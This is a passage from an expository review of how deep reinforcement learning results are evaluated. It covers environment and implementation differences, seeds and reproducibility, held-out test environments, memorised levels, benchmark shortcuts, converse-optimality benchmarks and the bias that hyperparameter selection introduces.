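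Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds. On the Gym version of the hopping task, the two model-based algorithms did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version they earned no reward, while SAC made some progress. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about model-based learning for hopping robots depending on which version they used.

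They also tested a third version, Gym without the early ending, to see whether that rule explained the difference. MBPO did poorly, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so the rule explains only part of the difference. The DeepMind version isn't too hard for all model-based methods, since TD-MPC2 does well on it.

The early ending had a clearer effect on DIAYN, an algorithm that learns without any reward. It tries to learn a set of "skills" that a second network can tell apart. In the original paper, which used early endings, the robot learned various ways of moving. On the DeepMind version, Voelcker and colleagues found that the robot fell into a different fixed pose for each skill and stayed there. Poses are easy to tell apart, and nothing stopped the robot from lying down. The published claim that DIAYN discovers skills therefore depended partly on the early ending.

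One objection is that robots with different joints and rewards are different tasks. Voelcker and colleagues answer that people use benchmarks hoping the results will carry over to similar problems, and that these two problems are about as similar as two tasks can be. Their evidence covers one robot and a few algorithms, so it cannot show how often rankings change in this way.

### One instance standing for a whole task

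A task may have many instances even when the simulator and its settings are fixed. "Traffic signal control" covers every junction in a city, with its own lanes, turns and traffic. Papers typically test on one or a few. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this task underspecification and propose averaging over the whole family:

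$$E = \sum_{i} s_i \, p_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the algorithm's score on instance $i$ and $p_i$ is the importance of that instance. A separate agent trains on each instance, so no single policy has to handle every junction. The evaluation tests whether the algorithm works across the family.

Jayawardana and colleagues took six methods from RESCO, a traffic benchmark, and tested them on 164 junctions modelled on Salt Lake City, weighted by how often each type occurs. The score is the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed timer, so the timer scores 1 and lower is better. IPPO, a version of PPO for traffic lights, scored 0.84 on the single junction that represents the earlier benchmark results, but 1.7 across the 164 junctions, the worst of the six. A tuned fixed timer and a simple rule called Max pressure both beat all four learning methods. The researchers caution that these results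 are not a case against reinforcement learning for traffic lights, since their aim was to test the method of evaluation.

Standard control tasks showed the same problem. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All four algorithms they tried reached the maximum score on the usual version, but some scored lower than others over a family of 576 variants. Testing a whole family takes a lot of computation, and they found that grouping similar junctions and testing one from each group gave reasonable estimates with half as many instances. A laboratory that cannot do even that can still name the junction it used and limit its claim to that junction.

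Simulators built for one application may also contain mistakes that nobody outside the project has looked for. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five recurring defects in the reward function, environment model and state encoding, and measures each in an electric-vehicle charging benchmark. Several of the checks for these defects are routine, but skipping them can bias a comparison without causing any visible error.

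### The same algorithm in different code

An algorithm's name, like an environment's, doesn't specify exactly what was run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested three public implementations of TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the predecessor of PPO, with the same hyperparameters, running each for two million steps with five seeds. With the default network on HalfCheetah, the original code averaged 1,939 points, the version in the rllab library 834, and the one in OpenAI's Baselines library 205. A new algorithm that scored 1,500 would have beaten the two library versions but lost to the original. Three versions of DDPG, another algorithm for continuous control, scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 in the same test.

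The ranking of the TRPO versions changed on Hopper, where the Baselines code scored 2,828 and the original 2,674, so one broken version can't explain the differences in scores. Henderson and colleagues recommended that a baseline at least match the results of its original code before anyone compares a new method with it.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the source of such differences in PPO. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the paper mentioned barely or not at all. The additions included rescaling rewards by a running estimate of their spread, normalising observations, starting the network from a special set of weights, and lowering the learning rate during training. None of them depends on PPO's clipped objective, and most work equally well in TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained each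 algorithm with and without them, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

A reader of the original papers would compare standard PPO with plain TRPO, and on Hopper PPO leads by 470 points. Once TRPO has the additions, the lead falls to 47. On Humanoid, PPO leads plain TRPO by 220 points but trails TRPO with the additions by 224. PPO with the additions but without clipping also beat plain PPO on all three tasks. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the additions explain most of PPO's advantage.

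The comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because its best combination of additions was found by search, while PPO's came from the existing code. TRPO also received one extra schedule. These advantages weaken the result on Humanoid in particular, but not the finding that both algorithms improved with the additions on all three tasks.

Results can still depend on the implementation, even with libraries that many people use and maintain. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO with the same hyperparameters on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game. Half of the runs in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% in RLlib and Tianshou.

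Tianshou's developers traced their library's performance gap to a misleading code example in their repository. A researcher who copied the example would have published weaker PPO results than the library can produce. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO, and Hundal and colleagues accept that they may have misconfigured RLlib's version.

The three stronger versions did about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. One cause was the maximum length of an episode. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped a game after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while Baselines let it run longer. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points and the others about 0.9 million. When Baselines used the same limit, its average fell to 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared on three of the nine games. Two other differences, in how the libraries clip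 and average gradients, turned out not to matter.

Some of the other six differences may be due to chance. Hundal and colleagues ran one test per game at the 5% level, and 56 such tests would produce about three false positives even if the versions were identical. Most of the six differences are small enough to be false positives, but the one on Chopper Command is not, since Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL scored 5,500 to 6,100 there and Baselines scored about 900.

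Hundal and colleagues also found 23 papers, published from 2017 to 2024, that treated versions of an algorithm as interchangeable. Using the version of DDPG in Stable-Baselines3, they repeated part of one, a 2017 study that recommended hyperparameters for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Of its three recommendations, only the one on batch size still held. The larger network did no better than a smaller one, and leaving rewards unscaled was no better than scaling them.

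### What counts as repeating a result

Someone checking a published result can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or test the conclusion in a different setting. Nagarajan and colleagues use *replicability* for an exact repetition that gives the same numbers, and *reproducibility* for an experiment with minor differences that gives the same qualitative result.

Running the original code shows whether it produced the reported numbers. It cannot reveal a mistake in the code, because the rerun repeats the mistake, but it is still a sensible first step before building on someone else's work. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026), a study of how well published controllers for computing systems cope with disturbances, fully tested a controller only if its original results could be reproduced. One controller reproduced six published measures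 to within 0.4%, but only when it kept learning during the test, as its designers intended. When frozen after training, it had a cost of 609, compared with 204 when it kept learning, but a later test gave the opposite result. For another controller, the simulator was public but the physical testbed was not, so the comparison had to be narrower.

Reimplementing a method from its paper tests whether the paper describes everything that matters. The nine additions in PPO show how easily a paper can leave something out. But when the new version doesn't reproduce the original results, the reason is hard to find. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports trouble matching an earlier paper's results and gives three likely reasons: the original code set no seeds, the new code did some of the mathematics differently, and the library versions had changed.

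Running an algorithm in a new setting tests whether a conclusion holds beyond one implementation of the environment. For example, algorithms that first succeeded on Gym's Hopper can be tested on DeepMind's version. Failure there would not make the original results wrong, but it would limit the conclusions they support.

### Why the same seed can give a different run

Two runs with the same seed may still differ on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. This changes the agent's network slightly, and eventually the agent chooses a different action. It then collects different experience, and the two runs drift apart.

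Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect using a version of DQN with separate seeds for the starting weights, the exploratory actions, the choice of stored experience for each update and the do-nothing actions at the start of a game. With all the seeds fixed and PyTorch's deterministic GPU calculations switched on, five runs on Breakout produced identical curves. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time, with five runs each. When only the GPU calculations varied, the final scores had a standard deviation of 12.4% of their average. When only the starting weights varied, the figure was 43.6%. With five runs per group on one game, these percentages are rough, but they are enough to show that fixing the seeds alone did not make the results repeatable.

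Deterministic code can still give different results on different machines. The same program gave identical learning curves in repeated runs on each of two machines, but the curves differed between the machines, which had different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. More recently, *GzDRL* (2026), which connects reinforcement learning to the robot simulator Gazebo, achieved matching curves for five PPO runs with the same seed, hardware and settings. Five different seeds gave widely different curves.

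Exact repetition is mainly useful for finding bugs, because a researcher can change one line and know that the change caused any difference in the results. It adds no evidence for an algorithm, because five identical runs count as one and their agreement doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with another seed.

### What to release

The NeurIPS conference does not require authors to publish code. Its checklist, as it appears in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), asks for some reasonable way to reproduce the results, and detailed instructions can be enough. In reinforcement learning, instructions are often not enough, because the results may depend on settings the authors did not know they had chosen, such as a library's default episode length.

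The scores of individual runs are the easiest results to publish and among the most useful. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the runs failed and scored close to zero. These scores were more than one standard deviation below the average, so a reader who saw only the average and standard deviation would not have known about the failures. An experiment with two algorithms, two tasks and 30 runs of each algorithm on each task has 120 final scores, which fit in a small text file.

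A release that lets others repeat the result and check the analysis would contain:

- **The environment:** its exact version and every setting, including defaults. For Atari these are frame skip, frame stacking, action set, random starts, reward clipping, life loss, sticky actions and maximum episode length, with a note of any that differ between training and testing. For a custom simulator, the simulator itself and the list of instances used.
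- **The code:** the exact version of the new algorithm and of every baseline, any changes to a library's implementation, and the commands that produce each result.
- **The hyperparameters:** all of them for every algorithm, including those left at their defaults, and how the authors chose them.
- **The software and hardware:** library versions, operating system and GPU model, ideally with a container that recreates the software.
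- **The seeds:** their values, what each one controls, and whether the GPU calculations were deterministic.
- **The scores:** the raw score of every run on every environment, failed runs included, with the full learning curves and the script that turns them into the published figures.

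## Separating test environments from training environments

Even an exactly reproducible result may show little if the agent memorised the levels used to score it, or if its designer tried hundreds of settings on the games in the results table. Supervised learning guards against both problems with a test set, but in reinforcement learning at least four different things could serve as one.

### Four meanings of "test"

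CoinRun is a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers never run out of levels. Suppose a laboratory trains PPO on 500 of them. It could then run any of these tests:

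| What is new in the test | Example | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes of the same environment | The same 500 levels again, with learning paused | This policy does well on these levels | Whether the policy responds to the screen or repeats memorised moves |
| Unseen levels from the same generator | Levels outside the 500 | The policy has learned something that works on the levels this generator typically produces | Levels the generator rarely or never produces; other games |
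| Unseen environments in the same suite | PPO, with the same settings, trains from scratch on other games of a similar style | The algorithm and its settings work on new tasks of this style | Tasks with other kinds of observation, action or reward |
| A different family of tasks | The same PPO trains on simulated robots | The algorithm works on at least two quite different kinds of task | Every family that nobody has tried |

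Researchers can test a frozen policy on fresh episodes or unseen levels. In a new environment, they normally test the algorithm by training a new agent, because an existing policy may not be able to act there. A CoinRun policy, for example, cannot control a robot's joints. Researchers do not tune the algorithm on the new environment, but the agent still learns there. The laboratory that tuned on Hopper and Swimmer and tested on HalfCheetah and Walker2d used unseen environments from the same suite.

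Testing an algorithm on a different family of environments can expose settings that suit only the original family. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, ran Rainbow on Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. Rainbow, which was designed for Atari, learned almost nothing with its default settings, but it improved greatly once eight parallel workers averaged their updates. By contrast, a version of PPO tuned on Procgen performed competitively on Atari. The two suites are fairly similar, since Procgen imitates the style of Atari games, so neither result is much evidence about how well settings transfer to robotics.

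### Evaluation overfitting

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) described the problem in general terms in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. An experiment is meant to represent a wider range of conditions, which they call the target distribution. *Evaluation overfitting* occurs when an algorithm performs well in the experiment but poorly across the target distribution.

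Whiteson and colleagues distinguish two types of overfitting. In *data overfitting*, the learned policy fits one particular sample of data too closely, as a classifier may fit its training images. In *environment overfitting*, the learning algorithm itself is too closely tailored to one environment. Their extreme example is an "algorithm" for Mountain Car that contains the optimal policy from the start and so beats every competitor that actually learns. Ordinary design choices, such as how to represent the state or what learning rate to use, can also tailor an algorithm to its environment, though to a lesser degree. Whiteson and colleagues think environment overfitting is worse in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because the designer usually has the simulator, and can use its unlimited data to try out settings until little about the test remains uncertain. They say this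 bias is typically unintentional.

Researchers can also overfit an algorithm to the length of an experiment. Castro mentions BBF, an algorithm built for the 100,000-step Atari benchmark. Its developers also ran it for longer to check that they had not overfitted it to short runs.

As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues propose a *generalised environment*, a probability distribution over a set of environments. Each test trial uses a new environment drawn from this distribution. In one example, the agent must hover a helicopter in wind that differs from trial to trial. The designer can tune the agent freely but cannot know which wind it will face in a test.

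A benchmark that draws its environments from a distribution can be open or secret. In the open version, everyone knows the distribution, the algorithm's designer tunes on samples from it, and the evaluator draws new samples for the test. This works for comparing algorithms published years apart, but a designer can still fit the distribution itself, which matters if it only approximates the real conditions. In the secret version, the designer sees only a fixed set of tuning environments and a trusted third party keeps the rest. This protects better against overfitting but probably works only for one-off events such as competitions. For example, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers of the NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition built four new environments, beyond the 16 public ones, to evaluate the submissions.

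Whiteson and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that the choice of test changes which methods look useful. They used *tile coding*, which divides the range of each observation into cells and learns a value for each cell. In ordinary tile coding the range must be set in advance, while an adaptive version adjusts its cells to the values observed so far. On a single environment, adapting gives no advantage because the designer can find the range by trial and error.

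They therefore built many variants of Mountain Car and two other small tasks, with randomly transformed observations, random noise in the dynamics and varying starts. They compared adaptive tile coding with a version whose fixed range covered every variant, and with a "cheater" that received the correct range for each variant. They tried 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 tuning environments, then ran the best one on 100 new environments. The adaptive method clearly beat the fixed-range one on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. They admit that they designed the variants to favour adaptation, so the experiment shows that testing on varied environments can reveal such an advantage, but not that adaptive tile coding is better in general.

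### The five training games of Atari

The Atari benchmark began with a proper split between tuning games and test games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) chose five games for tuning: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For the test games, they started from the 381 Atari games then listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that met criteria such as having a single-player mode, and drew 50 of those at random. They wrote that ideally researchers would evaluate an agent on the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

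Choosing the test games at random matters as much as separating them from the training games. Castro's comparison of DQN and Rainbow showed that the ranking of two algorithms can depend on the subset of games, so a researcher who picks the test games by hand can determine which algorithm wins, even by accident.

Bellemare and colleagues' own results showed why the split was useful. They combined an older learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), with five ways of describing the game to the agent, four based on the screen and one on the console's memory. One of the screen-based descriptions, DISCO, tried to detect the objects in the image. It did reasonably well on the tuning games, scoring 755 on Asterix against 862 for the simplest description. Its performance dropped sharply on the unseen games, where it scored 70 on Zaxxon against 1,392 for the simplest description and 2,720 on H.E.R.O. against 6,053,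 though it won on Boxing by 12 to −3. Results from the five tuning games alone would have made DISCO look slightly weak, but the 50 others showed that it was much less robust than the alternatives.

By 2017, Machado and colleagues found that later work had applied the split between training and test games inconsistently. Some researchers chose hyperparameters using the whole suite, and others chose them separately for each game. Machado and colleagues asked the field to return to separate training and test games, arguing that a suite of about 60 games is small enough to overfit.

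### Memorised levels

Whiteson and colleagues were less worried about policies that overfit, since an evaluator can always generate fresh data. Work on deep networks in 2018 showed that this was too optimistic. If an environment has only a few fixed levels, fresh data come mostly from levels the policy was trained on.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents could all earn optimal rewards in training and still perform drastically differently in testing. Its experiments used generated mazes, and the agents were very good at memorising individual training levels. Sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent this. With sticky actions, for example, an agent can memorise a maze and still cope with an occasional repeated step.

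*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports an even larger gap on a game modelled on Zelda. Policies trained on one level scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random actions on others. Training on four levels instead of one helped only marginally.

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. They repeated the experiment five times with new level sets and averaged each agent's score over 10,000 episodes, with no further learning. With the standard Atari network, agents overfitted substantially when they had fewer than 4,000 levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents with unlimited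 levels, which saw about two million, did best in the test.

Measuring the gap between training and test scores also changed which techniques looked worthwhile. Supervised learning has standard ways to reduce overfitting, such as penalising large weights or altering the training images, but reinforcement learning researchers seldom used them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was probably because the methods bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. On 500 CoinRun levels, all the standard methods they tried improved test scores, but making the environment or the policy more random helped more than any of them. This doesn't contradict the maze results, since randomness can narrow a gap without closing it.

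Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with four seeds. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set grew past a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a natural curriculum.

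Cobbe and colleagues then imitated the usual Atari arrangement. Every episode began at the same first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next, always in the same order. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, and a learning curve would have shown steady progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order for the test, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An Atari learning curve would not reveal this failure.

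The standard Procgen protocol trains on 500 levels per game and tests on the full range of levels. Laboratories with less computing power can use an easier setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about 3 GPU-hours per game with PPO instead of 24. The figure of 500 is a compromise, chosen to be close to the point where agents begin to generalise. In some games, the gap between training and test scores at 500 levels is small only because the agent also does badly on the training levels, so a paper should report both scores and not only the difference.

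### A protocol with training, validation and held-out cases

A more recent benchmark, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) present in *EvoPolicyGym*, uses all three parts of the supervised arrangement. The learner is unusual. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model that writes and runs programs, and it improves a policy by editing Python code instead of adjusting a neural network. The environments are 16 standard tasks, including simulated robots, driving and small grid mazes. One run works as follows:

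1. **Training.** The coding agent has 128 episodes to spend. It submits a policy, chooses how many episodes to use on it, and receives the returns, a record of each step and any error messages. It then edits the code and submits again. A policy that crashes still uses up the episodes it requested.
2. **Validation.** When the run ends, a server tries every working version of the policy on 16 hidden cases, each with its own starting conditions. It keeps the version with the highest average return, or the later one if two versions tie.
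3. **Test.** The server runs that version on 32 further hidden cases and reports the average.

The coding agent never sees the validation or test cases or their results. The third step is necessary because the second step picks the version with the highest score. The best of many versions on 16 cases probably scored well partly by luck, just as the best of ten evaluations overstates an agent's performance. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, the best score in GPT-5.5's run was 271, while the selected policy scored 249 on the held-out cases. Selection would produce a drop like this, but with so few cases it could also be due to chance.

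The protocol protects the final score from everything the coding agent did during the run. However, each score comes from one run of one model on one environment, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the model started again. Claude Opus 4.7 gets a win over GPT-5.5 on Ant, a four-legged robot, for scoring 990.1 against 989.6, and another pair of runs could easily reverse it. The difference is much larger on BipedalWalker, where GPT-5.5 scored 249, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −16 and a random policy scored −101, but each model still had only one run.

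The held-out cases also vary less than the term "held-out" suggests. A new HalfCheetah case is an episode with a slightly different starting position, while a new CarRacing case has a new track, which makes it closer to an unseen level. All 16 tasks are public and well known, so a language model's training text may include descriptions of them or controllers for them. Hiding the starting conditions doesn't prevent this.

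### Passing a robot test without reading the instructions

A test can be properly separate from training and still fail to measure what people think it measures. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined five popular benchmarks in which a simulated robot arm has to carry out an instruction given in words. Most of the policies learn from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, but reinforcement learning benchmarks can have the same fault. LIBERO is the most popular of the five, and 79 preprints reported results on it in March 2026 alone.

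People read a high LIBERO score as a sign that a policy understands instructions and has broad skill from large-scale training on robot data. Jiang and colleagues built a small policy with neither. It had about 90 million parameters and no means of processing language. In place of the instruction it received a number saying which task this was, and it learned a separate internal code for each number. That was possible because every instruction comes from a fixed public list. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of the most-cited large model on each benchmark and with the best published result:

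| Benchmark | Small policy without language | Most-cited large model | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 | 53.7 | 98.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4 | 72.8 | 96.1 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 49.6 | 79.2 |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the small policy came within one percentage point of the best result. These scores are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues report the best of several saved versions, but that could hardly have raised the policy to 99% if it needed language. The shortcut fails on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa. They conclude that a high LIBERO score is not enough to show general skill, though a high-scoring policy may still have it.

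They also asked whether the published policies had overfitted to the particular test cases or to the narrow range from which those cases came, the same distinction Recht and colleagues used in their study of ImageNet. Drawing new LIBERO starting positions from the original generator changed the success rates of three policies by less than a percentage point, so these policies had not overfitted to the particular cases.

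The most common protocol for the CALVIN benchmark trains on three table scenes and tests on a fourth, and the score is the average number of tasks completed in a chain of five. The blocks may start anywhere within a range during training but always start in the same places in the test, which makes the test easier than training in that respect. When Jiang and colleagues let the test blocks start anywhere in the training range, the score fell by 1.03 tasks for a policy called X-VLA, 0.75 for GR-1 and 0.50 for RoboFlamingo. New test sequences with the original block positions changed the scores by at most 0.11.

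A third weakness is that a benchmark may leave the source of the training data open. SimplerEnv tests policies in a simulation of a real robot, and people take success there as evidence that skills learned from real demonstrations carry over, but its rules do not specify where the training data must come from. X-VLA, trained broadly on real and simulated robots, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. Jiang and colleagues trained tiny policies, one per task, on 120 demonstrations recorded in the simulator under conditions very close to the test conditions, and these succeeded in 91. A held-out test therefore needs a rule about what may go into training. It also helps to run a policy that clearly lacks the skill in question, because if that policy passes, the test does not require the skill.

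### Tests with a known optimal policy

All of these tests rank algorithms against one another. They do not show how close the best algorithm is to optimal, because the best possible score is unknown on most environments. *Converse optimality* avoids this problem. Researchers choose the optimal result first and then construct an environment to match.

The construction rests on the *value function* $V^*(s)$, here the lowest total discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that this cost equals the cost of the best action now plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

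$$V^*(s) = \min_a \left\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] \right\}$$

Take a cart whose state $s$ is its distance from a target, and let the action $a$ be a push. Each step costs $s^2 + a^2$, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state is $f(s) + a$, where $f$ is still to be chosen. Now decide that the optimal value will be $V^*(s) = 2s^2$. The best push minimises $a^2 + 0.9 \times 2\,(f + a)^2$, which gives $a = -0.643 f$ and a minimum of $0.643 f^2$. The Bellman equation becomes

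$$2s^2 = s^2 + 0.643 f^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad f(s) \approx 1.247\, s$$

Without a push, the cart's distance from the target grows by about 25% at every step. The optimal push, $a = -0.802\,s$, reduces that distance to about 45% of its previous value at each step. Any learning algorithm can be run in this environment, and the designer knows the exact optimum.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, do this for systems with many state variables and random noise. With more than one dimension, many different functions $f$ satisfy the equation, and the designers use that freedom to make the motion nonlinear without changing the optimal value. Gaussian noise only adds a constant to it. They built robot arms with several joints, and vehicles that respond to commands with a delay. They then trained five algorithms from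 Stable-Baselines3 and computed the *optimality gap*:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{V^{\pi} - V^*}{|V^*|}$$

Here both values are in terms of reward, the negative of cost, so 0 is optimal and a more negative number is worse. The average gaps were:

| | Arm, varied starts | Arm, one fixed start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −332 | −65 | −16 |
| SAC | −165 | −1,510 | −7,760 |
| TD3 | −59 | −1,530 | −12,200 |
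| A2C | −2,360 | −1,110 | −5,600 |
| DDPG | −2,290 | −648 | −14,600 |

A leaderboard for the arm with varied starts would rank TD3 (an algorithm for continuous control, related to DDPG) first, even though its cost averaged about 60 times the optimum. When the arm always starts from the same state, PPO leads by a wide margin instead.

These results call for some caution, both because the ratio becomes huge whenever the optimal cost is small and because the confidence intervals are wide. PPO's interval on the arm with varied starts runs from −845 to −49 and overlaps TD3's. On the vehicle, PPO and A2C received far more interaction than the others, which Ibrahim and colleagues say explains part of PPO's lead.

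Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, add a way to test a range of environments at once, in the spirit of the generalised environment. They generated 160 control problems and compared two versions of PPO that differed only in the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), each trained on 80 of them. Results relative to each problem's optimum varied significantly more with one optimiser than with the other, with a variance ratio of about 2.6. A comparison on a single task could not have revealed this difference in consistency.

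Their method hides the optimal policy from the learner and uses it only for scoring. It also covers tasks where the agent observes only part of the state. In those tasks, the reference has to be the best policy that uses the same observations, because a policy that uses the full state would make any learner look worse than it is.

These environments are limited because someone has to construct them from equations. The original family has quadratic costs, Gaussian noise and actions that enter the dynamics linearly, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that success there does not guarantee success when those conditions don't hold. An algorithm designer who knows the construction could also build its form into the learner, which is environment overfitting again. These tests are better suited to measuring how far an algorithm falls short, and under which conditions, than to predicting its performance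 on Atari or a real robot.

### When the aim is one environment

An engineer who wants the best controller for one simulated plant may object that holding out test environments would only waste information, because there is no other plant to generalise to. Whiteson and colleagues largely agree, and explain why by distinguishing *fitting* from overfitting. Fitting means specialising an algorithm for the target distribution, which is always desirable. Overfitting means specialising it for the evaluation at the target's expense, which cannot happen when the target is a single environment and the evaluation uses that same environment.

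They add that such a problem hardly needs learning, since a planning method could compute the answer from a known environment. This is not true of a game like Go, which has too many positions for exact planning and where learning from simulated play has worked extremely well. But their point does help identify when the objection holds, which is when the simulator is the real object of interest and stays the same. Even then, the final score should come from fresh episodes.

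The objection applies in fewer cases than it first appears to. A plant with changing weather and inflow is a family of environments, like the helicopter in an unknown wind, and a controller tuned on one week's conditions may do badly the next. If the simulator only approximates the plant, the engineer can overfit the simulator's errors. A paper that recommends its algorithm for other plants also needs results from plants that were not used for tuning.

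## Tuning hyperparameters and choosing baselines

Researchers who have held out test environments still have to choose hyperparameters for their own algorithm and for every baseline. These choices can affect scores more than which algorithm is used, and papers often explain them poorly.

### Tuning as part of the algorithm

Running PPO requires choosing a learning rate, a clipping range and about twenty other hyperparameters. A published PPO score therefore measures PPO together with the method used to choose them, which may have been a systematic search, a researcher's intuition or a library's defaults.

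The number of hyperparameters in reinforcement learning algorithms has grown. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 3 in Q-learning (1989), 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 34 in Agent57 (2020), leaving out those that describe the network. Trying three values for each of Rainbow's 25 would take $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, combinations. Researchers can search only a tiny part of that space, and some search far more than others. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, report that IDAAC, an algorithm for Procgen games, had a tuning budget of 810 runs. They could not find out how the PPO baseline they used on simulated robots had been tuned.

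One algorithm can also behave like different algorithms under different hyperparameter settings. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi et al., 2024) points out that some settings make DQN a very slow learner that copes well with noise, while others make it a fast learner that can follow a changing target. Tuning DQN for a task is in effect choosing between these learners.

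### Why the winning configuration looks better than it is

Suppose a laboratory tries $k$ configurations with $n$ runs each and reports the average of the best one. Suppose also that all the configurations are equally good, with true mean $\mu$, and that single runs vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each configuration's average is then roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the laboratory reports the largest of $k$ such averages. Its expected value is

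$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \bar{G}_i\right] = \mu + m_k \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, k \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{k-1} \, dz$$

where $\bar{G}_i$ is the average of configuration $i$, and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. The integral follows from the fact that the maximum lies below $z$ only if all $k$ draws do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^k$. For ten configurations $m_k$ is about 1.54, so with three runs each the reported score exceeds the true mean by $1.54/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.89$ standard deviations of a single run. The overstatement grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of runs:

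| Configurations tried | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 1.03 | 0.59 |

Algorithm X was meant to gain 500 points over PPO on HalfCheetah. If single runs have a standard deviation of 600, tuning X on the same task with ten configurations and three runs each would inflate its reported score by about 530 points. X would then appear, on average, to beat PPO by more than 500 points even if it were no better, as long as PPO's score was unbiased and came from a fixed setting.

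Picking the configuration with the best score tends to overstate its performance, and this bias is largest when all the configurations are equally good. If one configuration is much better than the rest, it wins nearly every time and the bias almost disappears. Most searches probably fall in between, with a cluster of good settings that are hard to tell apart. Giving both algorithms the same number of configurations does not always cancel the bias, since an algorithm whose runs vary twice as much gains twice as much from picking the winner. The bias can also hurt a new method, as Patterson and colleagues note in their guide to experiments. If the baseline's performance is overstated, researchers may drop a useful idea.

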